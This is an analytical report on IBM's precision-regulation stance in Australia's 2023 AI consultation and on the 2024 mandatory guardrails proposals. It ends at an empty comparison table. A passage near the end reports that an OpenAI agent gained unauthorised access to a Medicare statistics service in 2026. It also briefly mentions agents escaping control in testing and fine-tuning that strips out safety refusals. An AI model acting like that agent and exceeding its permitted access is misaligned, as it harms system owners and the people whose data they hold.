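# IBM's 2023 submission on AI regulation in Australia, and the mandatory guardrails that followed

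## Australia's question and IBM's existing position, 2020 to mid-2023

In 2023 the Australian government asked the public whether the country needed new rules for artificial intelligence (AI). IBM argued in its submission that Australia should regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach the company calls precision regulation. The government went on to propose mandatory guardrails for AI. In Capital Brief's *Australia doesn't need sweeping new AI laws, IBM says*, an IBM vice-president advised the government to rely on existing rules instead.

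### What the department asked

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened the consultation on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The minister, Ed Husic, released it with a scientific report on generative AI, which produces text or images. In the press release for the launch, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic called the task "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with".

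Replies were first due on 26 July, but the consultation ran until 4 August, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), and about a fifth of the submissions came from people writing in a personal capacity. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page gives a total of 510 submissions, though some respondents had asked for privacy. The page's text gives the number published as 448, while its counter shows 447.

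The department began with the law Australia already had. Its stated aim, quoted in Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), was "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape". Much of the existing law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies to conduct whatever tool a person or company uses. The Privacy Act, for example, covers personal information whether a clerk or an algorithm handles it. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) notes that consumer law might also apply to algorithmic decisions that mislead customers. Other laws cover single sectors, such as medical devices, airline safety and financial services. Australia also had a set of voluntary AI Ethics Principles.

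Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, made a good case for technology-neutral law in its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023). It pointed to Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, which a royal commission had just condemned. Robodebt was unlawful and did serious harm, but it used no AI, so a statute that applied only to "AI" would have missed it. A weakness of much existing law is that it often gives a remedy only after somebody has been harmed. Ex ante rules set requirements that an organisation must meet beforehand, such as testing a product before release, and a major question for the consultation was whether Australia needed more of them.

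The department sketched a risk-based approach to new measures, in which an organisation's duties grow with the level of risk. Sidley and King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia* both summarise the draft's three levels.

| Level | Impact | Main duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training | Chess programs, spam filters, chatbots that point customers to a service |
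| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Full self-assessment, plain-language notices, meaningful human involvement, frequent monitoring | Preliminary credit checks on business borrowers, generative AI that assesses students and teachers, chatbots that point citizens to emergency services |
| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with outside expert review, published explanations, external audits | Surgical robots, real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

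Chatbots appear in two rows. The software may be identical, but a wrong answer wastes a few minutes of a shopper's time and could do far more harm to somebody in an emergency. So the department was sorting AI by use, as IBM wanted, before IBM replied. But its definitions are based on the severity of the impact and don't include its likelihood. Google and the Human Technology Institute, a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, asked for likelihood to count as well, according to HSF Kramer (2023), a law firm that sampled the submissions.

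The draft also had no level for uses too dangerous to allow. The European Union's proposed AI Act had one, and would have banned, among other things, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The department instead asked the public whether any uses should be banned, and asked separately how banning such activities would affect the technology sector and trade. Electronic Frontiers Australia criticised the second question, replying that one might as well ask how a ban on the mass imprisonment of politicians would affect exports.

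The department asked 20 questions, several of which related directly to the position IBM had already taken elsewhere. It asked when generic solutions to the risks of AI work better than technology-specific ones, and whether a risk-based approach suits some sectors more than others. Underlying these questions was the choice between passing a dedicated AI law and improving the general and sector laws already in force. The department also asked whether the approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to developers (organisations that build an AI model or system), deployers (organisations that use it) or both.

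It also asked how a risk-based approach could work for general-purpose AI, perhaps the hardest question on the list. General-purpose AI models, also called foundation models, have many different uses. They include the large language models behind chatbots. If the level of risk depends on the use, such a model has no single risk level. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, objected that the draft did not address the new dangers to public safety from the most capable of these models, often called frontier models. It also said that three broad risk levels would not target controls at the particular risks of each ordinary application.

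### Precision regulation as IBM published it in 2020

IBM had set out its position on AI regulation on 21 January 2020, the day before its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was to lead a panel on AI at Davos. BusinessLIVE's *IBM spearheading AI regulation and ethics debate at Davos* (2020) presented the launch mainly as a call for rules against bias, but IBM's paper, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, is broader. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran the company's new Policy Lab, wrote in it that it was "past time to move from principles to policy".

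IBM's scheme first distinguishes the "provider" of an AI system from its "owner". Providers contribute research, tools and programming interfaces in the early stages. Owners train, manage, operate or control the models that go into commercial use. One organisation can be both, and each should be responsible for what it is best placed to control.

This distinction resembles the one between developer and deployer, except that IBM counted training among the later, owner-side functions. That fits a business in which the vendor sells a toolkit and customers train models on their own data. It fits large language models less well, because the vendor does most of the training before any customer is involved.

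Next comes a first assessment of possible harm, which every provider and owner should carry out. It has four ingredients:

- the intended use;
- who the end-user is;
- how heavily that person would rely on the system;
- how much of the process is automatic.

Two products with the same purpose can carry different risks. Software that ranks loan applications for a bank officer to review is less automatic than software that rejects them outright, so it is less risky, other things equal. If the first look suggests low risk, a cursory appraisal is enough. If it suggests high risk, the organisation does a detailed assessment, documents it, keeps it for a minimum period and makes sure an auditor could check it.

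The company does the assessing in both rounds. IBM wanted auditable records, a weaker requirement than the outside expert review that Australia's draft later proposed for high-risk AI. HSF Kramer reports that Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society asked in its submission to the consultation who would classify each system's risk, given that some parties gain from underestimating it.

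That graded assessment is one of five duties IBM proposed for companies, under the heading "different rules for different risks". All five would be stricter where the risk is greater.

IBM thought a company should also designate a lead AI ethics official, responsible for internal guidance and for bodies such as an ethics board. The company should make the purpose of its AI systems clear to consumers and businesses, though it would not have to hand over source code or trade secrets, and harmless applications might need no such disclosure. If a system makes determinations or recommendations with significant consequences for a person, it should be able to show how and why it reached its conclusion. To support this, the company would keep audit trails for its input and training data and offer users documentation such as confidence measures and error analysis. It should also test its AI for bias,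 robustness and security, both before sale and once the system is in use. Owners would carry more of this last duty. They would often have to keep monitoring or retesting, since a model that continues to learn can drift, and they would have to make sure their use of the system complied with anti-discrimination, safety, privacy and employment law.

IBM asked less of governments. It said they should work with standards bodies on shared definitions and benchmarks, help pay for testbeds, and encourage companies to voluntarily adopt recognised standards and certification. One incentive it suggested was a "safe harbor", which would give some protection from liability to companies that certify their compliance with best practice.

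### High risk in IBM's comments on the European draft

IBM applied this position to a bill in 2021, when it commented on the EU's draft AI Act. It supported the draft's general design and repeated that the law should regulate high-risk use cases, not AI technology. IBM wrote that a system should count as high-risk when it meets criteria such as the severity and probability of certain serious harms to people. It gave no threshold for either and no rule for combining them, so its comment does not settle how to classify a system that could cause a very grave but very unlikely harm.

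The draft treated human-resources applications in general as high-risk, but IBM wanted the law to distinguish among them case by case. IBM also said that some of the technical duties were impossible to meet as written, because no data set is free of errors and no developer can guarantee that a user will "fully understand" a system. It supported the draft's list of prohibited practices, however, and said that it firmly opposed using facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

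IBM put most of its effort into general-purpose tools. It asked the EU to exclude them from the definition of an AI system, and proposed a clause under which suppliers of software components and pre-trained models would not count as "providers", the role that carried the main duties under the draft. A customer who used such a tool to build a high-risk system would have those duties instead. IBM acknowledged its interest in this, as many of its products were such tools. The argument still has some merit, because a toolkit vendor often cannot know what a customer will build. But the vendor of a pre-trained model is the party that knows how it was trained and on what data, and the proposed clause would have excused that vendor too.

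### What Montgomery told the Senate

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made the argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, sixteen days before Australia published its discussion paper. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and some people were calling for rules on generative AI itself. Montgomery (2023) said in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* that this "would be a serious error". She argued that AI is a tool like a wrench, which can help to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and that the rules for those products do not depend mainly on the wrench.

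The analogy to a wrench is limited because the case for regulating frontier models rests on the fear that, unlike a wrench, an AI model might have abilities its maker discovers only after selling it.

Montgomery asked Congress for stricter rules for riskier uses, clear official guidance on which uses are high-risk, transparency, and impact assessments. Her example of low risk was a chatbot that recommends restaurants, and her example of high risk was a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment. Under Australia's draft, a preliminary credit check on a business borrower would be only medium risk, so parties that agree on regulating uses by risk can still disagree about how risky a lending decision is.

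On transparency, Montgomery said that the law should require developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. She did not limit this duty to high-risk uses. It applies to the model itself, so it fits poorly with the slogan about regulating only uses. But in IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, Montgomery, Rossi and New urged policymakers to focus on deployers.

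### Which parts would be law

IBM's 2020 paper uses "should" for both binding law and company practice, so the two are easy to confuse. IBM did want governments to require disclosure. For bias testing, it thought that standards and incentives could bring about good practice "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". VentureBeat's *IBM unveils Policy Lab, advocates precision regulation of AI* took the proposal to mean laws that require companies to build trustworthy systems, which is fair for disclosure but too strong for bias testing.

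By 2023 IBM had shifted to supporting binding requirements. Montgomery wanted Congress to require impact assessments for higher-risk uses, including the results of bias tests, and to make companies attest that they had done them. She also wanted legal duties to keep monitoring and retesting high-risk systems after deployment, and to tell people, in certain uses, that they are dealing with an AI system.

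Other items were practices IBM followed and recommended to its peers. It published "factsheets" about its models, a little like nutrition labels, and its ethics board had helped decide that IBM would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. It is unclear whether the ethics official was a recommendation to companies or a request for Congress to act, because Montgomery testified that companies "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance. She did not ask for bans, which IBM had supported in Brussels.

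IBM wanted enforcement to rely on existing regulators and law as far as possible. A week after the hearing, in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, Montgomery opposed a new AI agency. She argued that the road-safety regulator already understands cars, so it should regulate self-driving ones, with more AI expertise and help from a central advisory body without regulatory powers. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, sent to the senators on 5 June, Montgomery (2023) added that the common law could handle most liability questions without a new framework. IBM did support a mechanism for finding harms that existing regulators cannot remedy, which is close to what Australia had begun to look for four days earlier.

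In the same answers, IBM ruled out a private right of action, so agencies would enforce the rules and the people harmed could not sue under them. Electronic Frontiers Australia also preferred existing law but disagreed with IBM about who should enforce it. It told the department that regulators can fail to act and lack the money to pursue every violation, so individuals and groups need to be able to bring their own cases.

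## What IBM told Australia in 2023, and how the argument holds up

The text of IBM's submission is not readily available, so its reasons for supporting precision regulation have to come from what IBM told other audiences in 2023. Montgomery's testimony to the US Senate is the fullest account. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, gave a shorter one in an October 2023 opinion article, Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023), which included the heading "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms". Neither discussed Australian law.

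### The argument for regulating uses

IBM's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The same AI model can do very different amounts of harm in different settings.
2. The regulators of each sector already know those settings.
3. Rules about a technology go out of date quickly.
4. So legal duties should apply to uses of AI, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses, and existing regulators should enforce them.

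The claim that harm depends on the setting is hard to dispute, and in its own draft the department rated chatbots differently depending on their use. Montgomery measured risk partly by the size and likelihood of the potential harm, and a regulator can hardly estimate either without knowing how the system will be used.

The case for sector regulators is also good, within limits. Krishna still made it in 2026, saying in FOX Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* that banking regulators had never treated AI as a different technology and were always going to regulate its uses, such as payments. Australia has such regulators. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and most superannuation funds, has taken a risk-based approach since 1999, according to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*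 (Fry, 2025). A new AI agency would have to learn banking from scratch. The Human Technology Institute (2023) similarly argued in its submission that existing legal obligations apply to AI, so the first step is to work out how.

But some uses of AI have no regulator like that. Australian employers must obey anti-discrimination law, but no regulator inspects hiring software before they start using it. ADM+S, an academic research centre on automated decision-making, told the department that some harms from AI have no legal remedy, HSF Kramer reports. Relying on existing regulators would leave those gaps unless Parliament gave the regulators new powers.

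*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) defends much the same view as IBM about rules going out of date. It recommends that regulators choose their targets by what AI systems do and what the consequences are. The alternative is often a technical proxy, such as a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. Such proxies can lose relevance as the technology changes, and can cover too much or too little. The paper compares them to legislation that responded to public worries about health by regulating crops altered with recombinant DNA. A breeder could escape such a law by producing a similar crop with another method, even if that crop raised the same worries.

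But lists of uses go out of date too. The EU's 2021 draft AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended use and had no special duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and legislators had to add rules for these models because their rules about uses had not anticipated them. The final Act places duties on the models' developers, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains.

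IBM's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premises. Montgomery told Congress that regulating generative AI as such would depart from a risk-based approach, but a risk-based approach only requires duties to grow with the level of risk. If some models are dangerous whatever their owners intend to do with them, a risk-based law should cover those models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) makes this point about frontier AI, arguing that regulating frontier models could be a way to implement a risk-based approach because it would concentrate on the systems with the highest risks. Montgomery's argument works only if the serious risks all come from particular uses, and most objections to precision regulation are objections to that claim.

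### Why IBM opposed licensing

A licensing regime would require companies to get official permission before developing or releasing certain AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested one at the same Senate hearing where Montgomery testified. In Australia, according to HSF Kramer, OpenAI recommended registration and licensing requirements for future generations of foundation models, and encouraged voluntary commitments while governments worked out their rules.

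OpenAI wanted licensing for future models in addition to regulation of uses. It told the department that it supported a risk-based approach, and Bartlett's Deloitte review of the submissions, *AI regulation in Australia*, lists it with Google and Meta as a supporter of sector-specific rules.

Krishna thought licensing would be "a serious blow to open innovation". He argued that it would raise costs, disadvantage smaller companies and open-source developers, and risk regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to benefit themselves. He compared AI with semiconductors, saying that "we have never licensed the invention of new chips" and that governments instead regulate when, where and how people use them.

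The worry about capture is reasonable. OpenAI, the best-known AI company in the world in 2023, could have handled a licence application much more easily than a university research group. But Krishna was arguing against licensing AI in general, while OpenAI had proposed licensing future foundation models. Few organisations could afford to train such models, so most businesses would never have needed a licence.

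Krishna's argument against licensing has more force for open-source developers. They can't control what people do with a model once anyone can download it, so a licensing body might refuse permission to publish it at all. That would be a real loss if the model was harmless, but the lack of control would be a good reason to refuse if it was dangerous, and Krishna did not explain how regulating uses would deal with that case. He also did not discuss registration, which would avoid most of his objections to licensing because it would let a government know who is training large models without giving it a veto.

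US export rules weaken the comparison with chips. Krishna was right that nobody needs a licence to invent a chip, but in October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, using thresholds for technical performance. This shows that a government can regulate a general-purpose technology partly by how capable it is, which is what supporters of rules for frontier models want.

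Krishna wanted the law to hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable instead of requiring licences. An employer could not escape a discrimination charge by blaming its software, and a developer whose financial algorithm promoted fraud would be liable for the harm. This goes further than IBM's 2021 request that the EU excuse suppliers of pre-trained models from the main duties in its draft Act. However, liability mostly takes effect after the harm, whereas a licence applies beforehand. Damages may be enough to make a lender careful, but they are less useful against a very large disaster, since a company can't pay out more than it has.

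### Models without a single use

Use-based rules work best when a developer builds a system for one task. A company that makes software to read mammograms knows who will use it, on which patients, and which regulator to ask. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* observes that this knowledge makes it easier to comply with technology-neutral law. The developer of a large language model doesn't have that knowledge in advance.

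Montgomery and colleagues accepted that foundation models can pose new risks and amplify old ones, and gave the example of hallucination, when a model produces plausible but false content. They still thought the best response was to focus on deployers. When a bank builds a lending tool on a language model, the bank has chosen a use, and its regulator can judge that use without considering the other things the model might do.

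This answer works well for the market IBM sells to, but less well for public chatbots. The company that trained the model often runs the chatbot too, and users decide what to use it for, such as checking the dose of a medicine or asking about a tenancy agreement. A law could classify the chatbot by its most dangerous likely use, but then nearly every capable chatbot would be high-risk, and the rule would in practice apply to the model. Krishna's own examples of serious consequences included misinformation and damage to the integrity of elections, but someone who uses a chatbot to invent stories about a candidate will not carry out an impact assessment beforehand.

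Montgomery and colleagues also asked policymakers to distinguish between business models, which might allow them to treat public chatbots separately. If so, a company's duties would depend on how it distributes its AI as well as on the final use.

The Gradient Institute agreed with IBM that context matters for ordinary applications, but it wanted frontier models treated separately. This seems better than either a purely use-based law or a single set of rules for all AI. A hospital's appointment software would not face rules written for frontier models, and a frontier developer could not avoid scrutiny by saying it had no particular use in mind. But somebody has to decide which models count as frontier models, and that probably means using a technical proxy that goes out of date.

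### Dangers that arise before deployment

Some risks arise before any customer uses the model. Thieves might copy it from the developer's servers, or staff might lose control of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) while testing it. A law that applies only to deployment would apply too late to prevent either.

IBM's own MoLFormer-XL, a foundation model for chemistry trained on data about 1.1 billion molecules, is a milder example. Montgomery and colleagues explain that it can predict properties such as whether a molecule will pass from the blood into the brain. That helps people design medicines, but in principle it could also help someone looking for a poison. Precision regulation's rules on use suit a drug company, which answers to a regulator and has a reputation to protect, but a poisoner would ignore them. Protection therefore depends on what the developer does earlier,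 such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and deciding who gets access.

After some researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most capable models, IBM's Montgomery told the Senate in 2023 that a pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today". Montgomery and colleagues asked policymakers to study emerging risks carefully. Both positions may have been sensible for the models of 2023, but the claim about control was about that year's systems and can't support a permanent rule against regulating models.

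Later events have made IBM's argument harder to rely on. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026. The government responded in November 2026 by proposing duties for frontier developers that cover development as well as deployment. Because the access was unauthorised, the organisation that ran the service could not assess the agent beforehand, as a deployer would under precision regulation.

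Fry raises a more basic difficulty. Regulators usually calculate risk as probability multiplied by impact, which works when they can list the possible outcomes and measure how often each one occurs. European meat inspectors, for example, can test for *Salmonella*. Fry argues that regulators can calculate neither probability nor impact for some kinds of AI, so they face uncertainty rather than risk in the usual sense. A scheme that sorts AI uses by risk then has no sound basis for classifying them.

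Montgomery argued that risk-based guardrails would cover unforeseen developments because they would apply to any application, including new ones. According to HSF Kramer, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also thought the approach was particularly good at dealing with unexpected events. They are right about a new product in a familiar category. If a company invents an entirely new way to screen job applicants, the rules for hiring still apply. But the approach doesn't help when the danger is an ability that nobody knew the model had. ADM+S wanted the law to require developers to look for risks during design and development, before any harm had occurred.

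### What deployers know and control

Precision regulation places many of its duties on deployers, who may lack the information to carry them out. A bank can test how a language model handles its loan applications, but it can't easily find out what data the developer trained the model on or what changed in last month's update.

The disclosure duty Montgomery wanted for developers would help, but it wouldn't give the bank the power to fix what it found. If the training data causes a bias, the bank can add checks, choose another supplier or abandon the project, but only the developer can retrain the original model.

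This is one reason to give developers duties of their own. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* calls it "a sensible starting point" to focus on the companies that build foundation models, because they generally have the resources and can take effective measures. It also warns about the companies that later modify those models. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, another company could undo that by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). Rules that bind only the original developer would therefore also leave a gap.

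*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies the same choice with a formal model. In it, one company creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular market. If the law requires safety assessments only from the creator, it risks giving the specialist a "free pass" to sell harmful applications. But a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard would. This can happen if the creator stops investing in safety and leaves the specialist to meet the legal minimum, which may be lower than the level the two companies would have reached without a standard.

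That result is theoretical, and real companies also worry about their reputations and lawsuits. Still, it weakens the case for the simplest version of IBM's position, in which the law focuses on deployers, because a mild law of that kind might be worse than none. IBM's fuller position, which includes disclosure and liability for developers, avoids some of the problem. A safety standard for both developers and deployers would avoid more of it.

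### IBM's commercial interest

IBM gains from rules that focus on deployers. Montgomery told the Senate that IBM "is not a consumer-facing company" and helps business clients use AI. The deployers in its market are therefore mostly its customers, who would carry most of the duties. Krishna acknowledged in an interview, *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, that the rules he supported would also expose IBM to legal risk, but he said the exposure was limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies.

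IBM also sells help with compliance. In his opinion article, Krishna argues for regulation and then turns to IBM's watsonx platform, which he said "ensures governance at every level", from gathering data to monitoring the finished model. Customers with more legal duties would have more reason to buy such a product, but they might also demand guarantees from IBM about the models it sells them, which would offset some of IBM's gain.

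IBM's commercial interest doesn't show that its argument is wrong. OpenAI's licensing proposal would have suited OpenAI, and Krishna was entitled to point out the danger. But IBM's interest is a reason to check the parts of its argument that best suit its business, above all the claim that deployers are the right people to regulate. That claim holds up well for lending and hiring but poorly for frontier models, which were not the main part of IBM's business.

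### Who decides which uses are high-risk

All the proposals depend on somebody sorting dangerous cases from harmless ones, and ADM+S had asked the department who would do this. IBM's answer combined official guidance with self-assessment by companies. An official list would settle obvious cases such as credit decisions. In borderline cases, a company that wanted to avoid expensive duties would judge its own product.

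Sector regulators would be more independent, but they might not agree with each other. Fry notes that European countries differ considerably in how they measure and evaluate food safety risks, even though they share the same regulations. Citing the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry also explains that a regulator has to decide who or what is at risk, and how much risk is tolerable, before it can sort anything into categories. No formula shows how many wrongly refused loans equal one surgical injury. Precision regulation leaves these decisions to whoever writes the list.

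Under IBM's 2020 criteria, a system tends to count as less risky if a human makes the final decision. Google also emphasised the need for a "human in the loop" in its submission to the department. ADM+S replied that human oversight can often obscure an AI system's problems rather than reveal them, which is a difficulty for IBM's criteria too. For example, a loan officer with 200 applications to get through may simply approve whatever the software recommends. The system would still tend to count as less risky under IBM's criteria, but the applicants would be no safer than if the software had decided alone.

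## The mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024, compared with IBM's position

On 17 January 2024, in its interim response to the consultation, the government promised to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In September the industry department proposed ten guardrails. For ordinary applications they resemble IBM's precision regulation, but the department also wanted them to apply to general-purpose models regardless of use, which goes against IBM's position.

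### What the government concluded in January 2024

The Australian Government concluded that existing laws probably do not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It said only that remedies after harm occurs needed more work. Respondents had identified at least ten bodies of law that might need updating or clarification. For example, it was uncertain whether a person who uses AI to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) could be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct.

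Submissions broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm, but disagreed about what kind of law was needed. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators. Consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. IBM's published views mostly matched those of the industry groups, though Montgomery had asked the US Congress for mandatory impact assessments, which go further than guidance.

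Respondents also generally supported a risk-based approach. However, some said that companies assessing themselves would underestimate the risk, and that the approach would not account for unpredictable risks, particularly from frontier models.

The government decided to focus on "legitimate, high-risk settings" and let low-risk uses "flourish largely unimpeded". King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government interim response on the regulation of AI* lists three uses the government had suggested it would cover: predicting whether somebody will reoffend, judging somebody's suitability for a job, and enabling a vehicle to drive itself. IBM seems to have liked this focus. TechRepublic's *IBM’s Matthew Candy Sees Evidence of Innovation in Australia’s 2024 Pursuit*, an interview with an IBM Consulting executive, has a section headed "Australian AI regulation right to focus on high risk use cases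 first". But the government also said it needed to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models.

### How the department defined high-risk AI

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the details in a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The public could comment from 5 September to 4 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

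The department proposed two categories of high-risk AI. One covers systems whose uses are known or foreseeable. To decide whether a use is high-risk, an organisation would consider six principles:

- the risk to a person's rights under Australian human rights law and Australia's international obligations;
- the risk to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- the risk of adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
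- the risk to groups of people or the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the risk to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law;
- the severity and extent of all these effects.

The sixth principle largely determines which systems count as high-risk, because almost any software could harm somebody slightly. The department included in it the likelihood of harm, which its 2023 draft had left out, and the effectiveness of any precautions. Like IBM in its comments on the European draft, the department gave no rule for weighing severity against likelihood.

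In the 2024 proposals paper's workplace examples, a service that scans CVs and determines whether each applicant is suitable would be high-risk. Rostering software could be too, for instance if it did not account for an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. IBM had asked the EU for this kind of distinction when it objected to treating all human-resources software as high-risk.

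The department asked whether the law should list high-risk uses, as the EU's Act and Canada's bill do, instead of setting out six principles. It worried that a list would catch some harmless uses. But IBM might have preferred a list, because companies would find one easier to apply than the principles and Montgomery had asked Congress for clear guidance on which uses are high-risk.

The other category is general-purpose AI. The department defined a general-purpose model as one that people can use or adapt for various purposes, either directly or inside other systems. It acknowledged that this definition depends on what the technology can do rather than on its intended use. It proposed a separate category because, it said, nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model, and by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it.

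The department had not settled which general-purpose models the guardrails would cover. It proposed to apply them to all such models, but elsewhere in the paper it described the category as "advanced, highly-capable" models. It also asked whether to use a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS. The paper's glossary defines FLOPS as a computer's speed in operations per second, whereas the EU and US thresholds were based on the total operations used to train a model.

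Read literally, the definition covers small language models that a student can download and run on a laptop, and it would be hard to justify applying every guardrail to all of them. IBM's objection to regulating the technology itself is strong here. The EU's version is more sensible because it places a few duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those that pose "systemic risk".

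### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would apply to developers and deployers but not to end-users. The department wanted each duty to go to whoever is best able to deal with the risk. In brief, organisations would have to:

1. Publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a strategy for complying with the rules.
2. Identify risks and reduce them, throughout the life of the system.
3. Secure the system and manage its data, including where the data came from and whether it is biased.
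4. Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and intervene.
6. Tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them or when they are interacting with AI, and make their best efforts to ensure that AI-generated content is detectable.
7. Give people a way to complain about the system or challenge its decisions.
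8. Share information along the supply chain, so that deployers know a model's limitations and developers hear about failures.
9. Keep records that let third parties check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, which certifies that the system complies with the guardrails, before release and periodically afterwards.

Much of this matches what IBM had already recommended, such as risk assessment, testing, disclosure and auditable records. The conformity assessment could go well beyond IBM's position, depending on who does it. The department suggested that the developer, a third party or a government body could do it. If developers assess their own systems, the result is close to IBM's 2020 scheme. If a government body has to certify each system before release, the certificate would work much like the licence that Krishna opposed.

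The record-keeping guardrail would also require any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities (abilities its developers did not anticipate) to disclose the training run to the government. Developers of general-purpose models would have to do adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Both duties would apply however a customer uses the model, so they address dangers that arise before deployment, which precision regulation handles badly.

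The department was more careful about human oversight than IBM had been in 2020. It recognised that involving a person in real time may be impractical and can make a system less reliable. In such cases, it wanted developers to let a human review the system's outputs later and reverse a decision if necessary. It also wanted the people overseeing a system to be qualified to interpret its outputs. That would partly answer ADM+S's worry that oversight can hide problems.

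### Three ways to make them law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three legal options and did not choose between them.

**Adapting sector laws** would mean each agency reviews its own legislation and adds the guardrails where they are missing. Businesses already know these laws, and a company that works in one sector would face less duplication. But agencies might define the same terms differently or decide that AI is not a priority. Rules could also apply before an AI system's release only where the existing framework allows this, as the one for medical devices does.

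**Framework legislation** would be a new statute that defines high-risk AI and the guardrails once for the whole economy. It would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to it. Existing regulators would then enforce it with their existing powers. The definitions would be consistent, but any gaps in those regulators' powers would remain.

**A new AI Act** would impose the duties directly, and an independent AI regulator would enforce them where existing regimes had gaps. That regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department suggested exempting sectors whose laws already gave similar protection, as Canada's bill did for medical devices. This option had the best coverage, but the department warned that it could duplicate existing duties and that setting up the regulator would take time and money.

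The paper also includes an argument against relying on existing law alone. Many Australian laws put obligations on deployers rather than developers, so sector-by-sector reform could leave developers out. In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), ACCAN, a consumer body for communications services, supported a mandatory, ex ante approach to high-risk AI across the whole economy. The government had effectively paused the programme by around mid-2025, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*.

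### What IBM said about the options

Montgomery gave IBM's view to Capital Brief during a visit to Australia. She opposed "a single regulatory body and a new law that governs every application of AI", and said the right place to start was existing laws and regulators, because the risks of AI would appear in "very domain specific ways".

She probably said this in October 2024. The Tech Council of Australia (2024) advertised a roundtable with her at IBM's Sydney office on 23 October, during a visit. The interview must have taken place after the government proposed the guardrails in September 2024, and probably no later than May 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that she had left IBM. She may instead have said it on a later visit, since Capital Brief and the Tech Council give her different job titles.

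She objected to something stronger than any of the three options. The proposed AI Act would not have governed every application, because it left low-risk uses alone and made room for sector laws. Her preference for existing regulators clearly fits the first option, and could also fit framework legislation, which existing regulators would enforce. The department agreed with her that harms from AI depend heavily on context. At least in the published remarks, she did not address the department's point that sector laws often fail to cover developers.

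It is unclear whether IBM also answered the 2024 consultation in writing. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 300 submissions and published most of them, but warned that technical problems might have left some out. IBM is also not named among the 245 numbered submissions to that year's Senate inquiry into AI, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*, which lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. One submission is confidential and several have the name withheld, so the list does not quite prove that IBM made no submission.

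IBM had other contact with the government. Its managing director in Australia spoke of "proactive steps to engage with government" on AI safeguards in TechRepublic's *IBM's Think 2024 News That Should Help Skills & Productivity Issues*. *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), from the AIIA, an association of IT companies, supported clear, risk-based regulation flexible enough to allow innovation.

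IBM's marketing department was more enthusiastic about new rules than Montgomery was. Timpson wrote in *IBM unveils watsonx to harness the power of AI for businesses* that the Australian government had "introduced new regulations", although it had only proposed the mandatory rules. The article also presented the launch of an IBM product as a response to demand.

### The proposals and IBM's position side by side

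IBM's column combines its statements from 2020 to 2024, which were not always consistent.

| Issue | IBM | Proposals paper |
|---|---|---|
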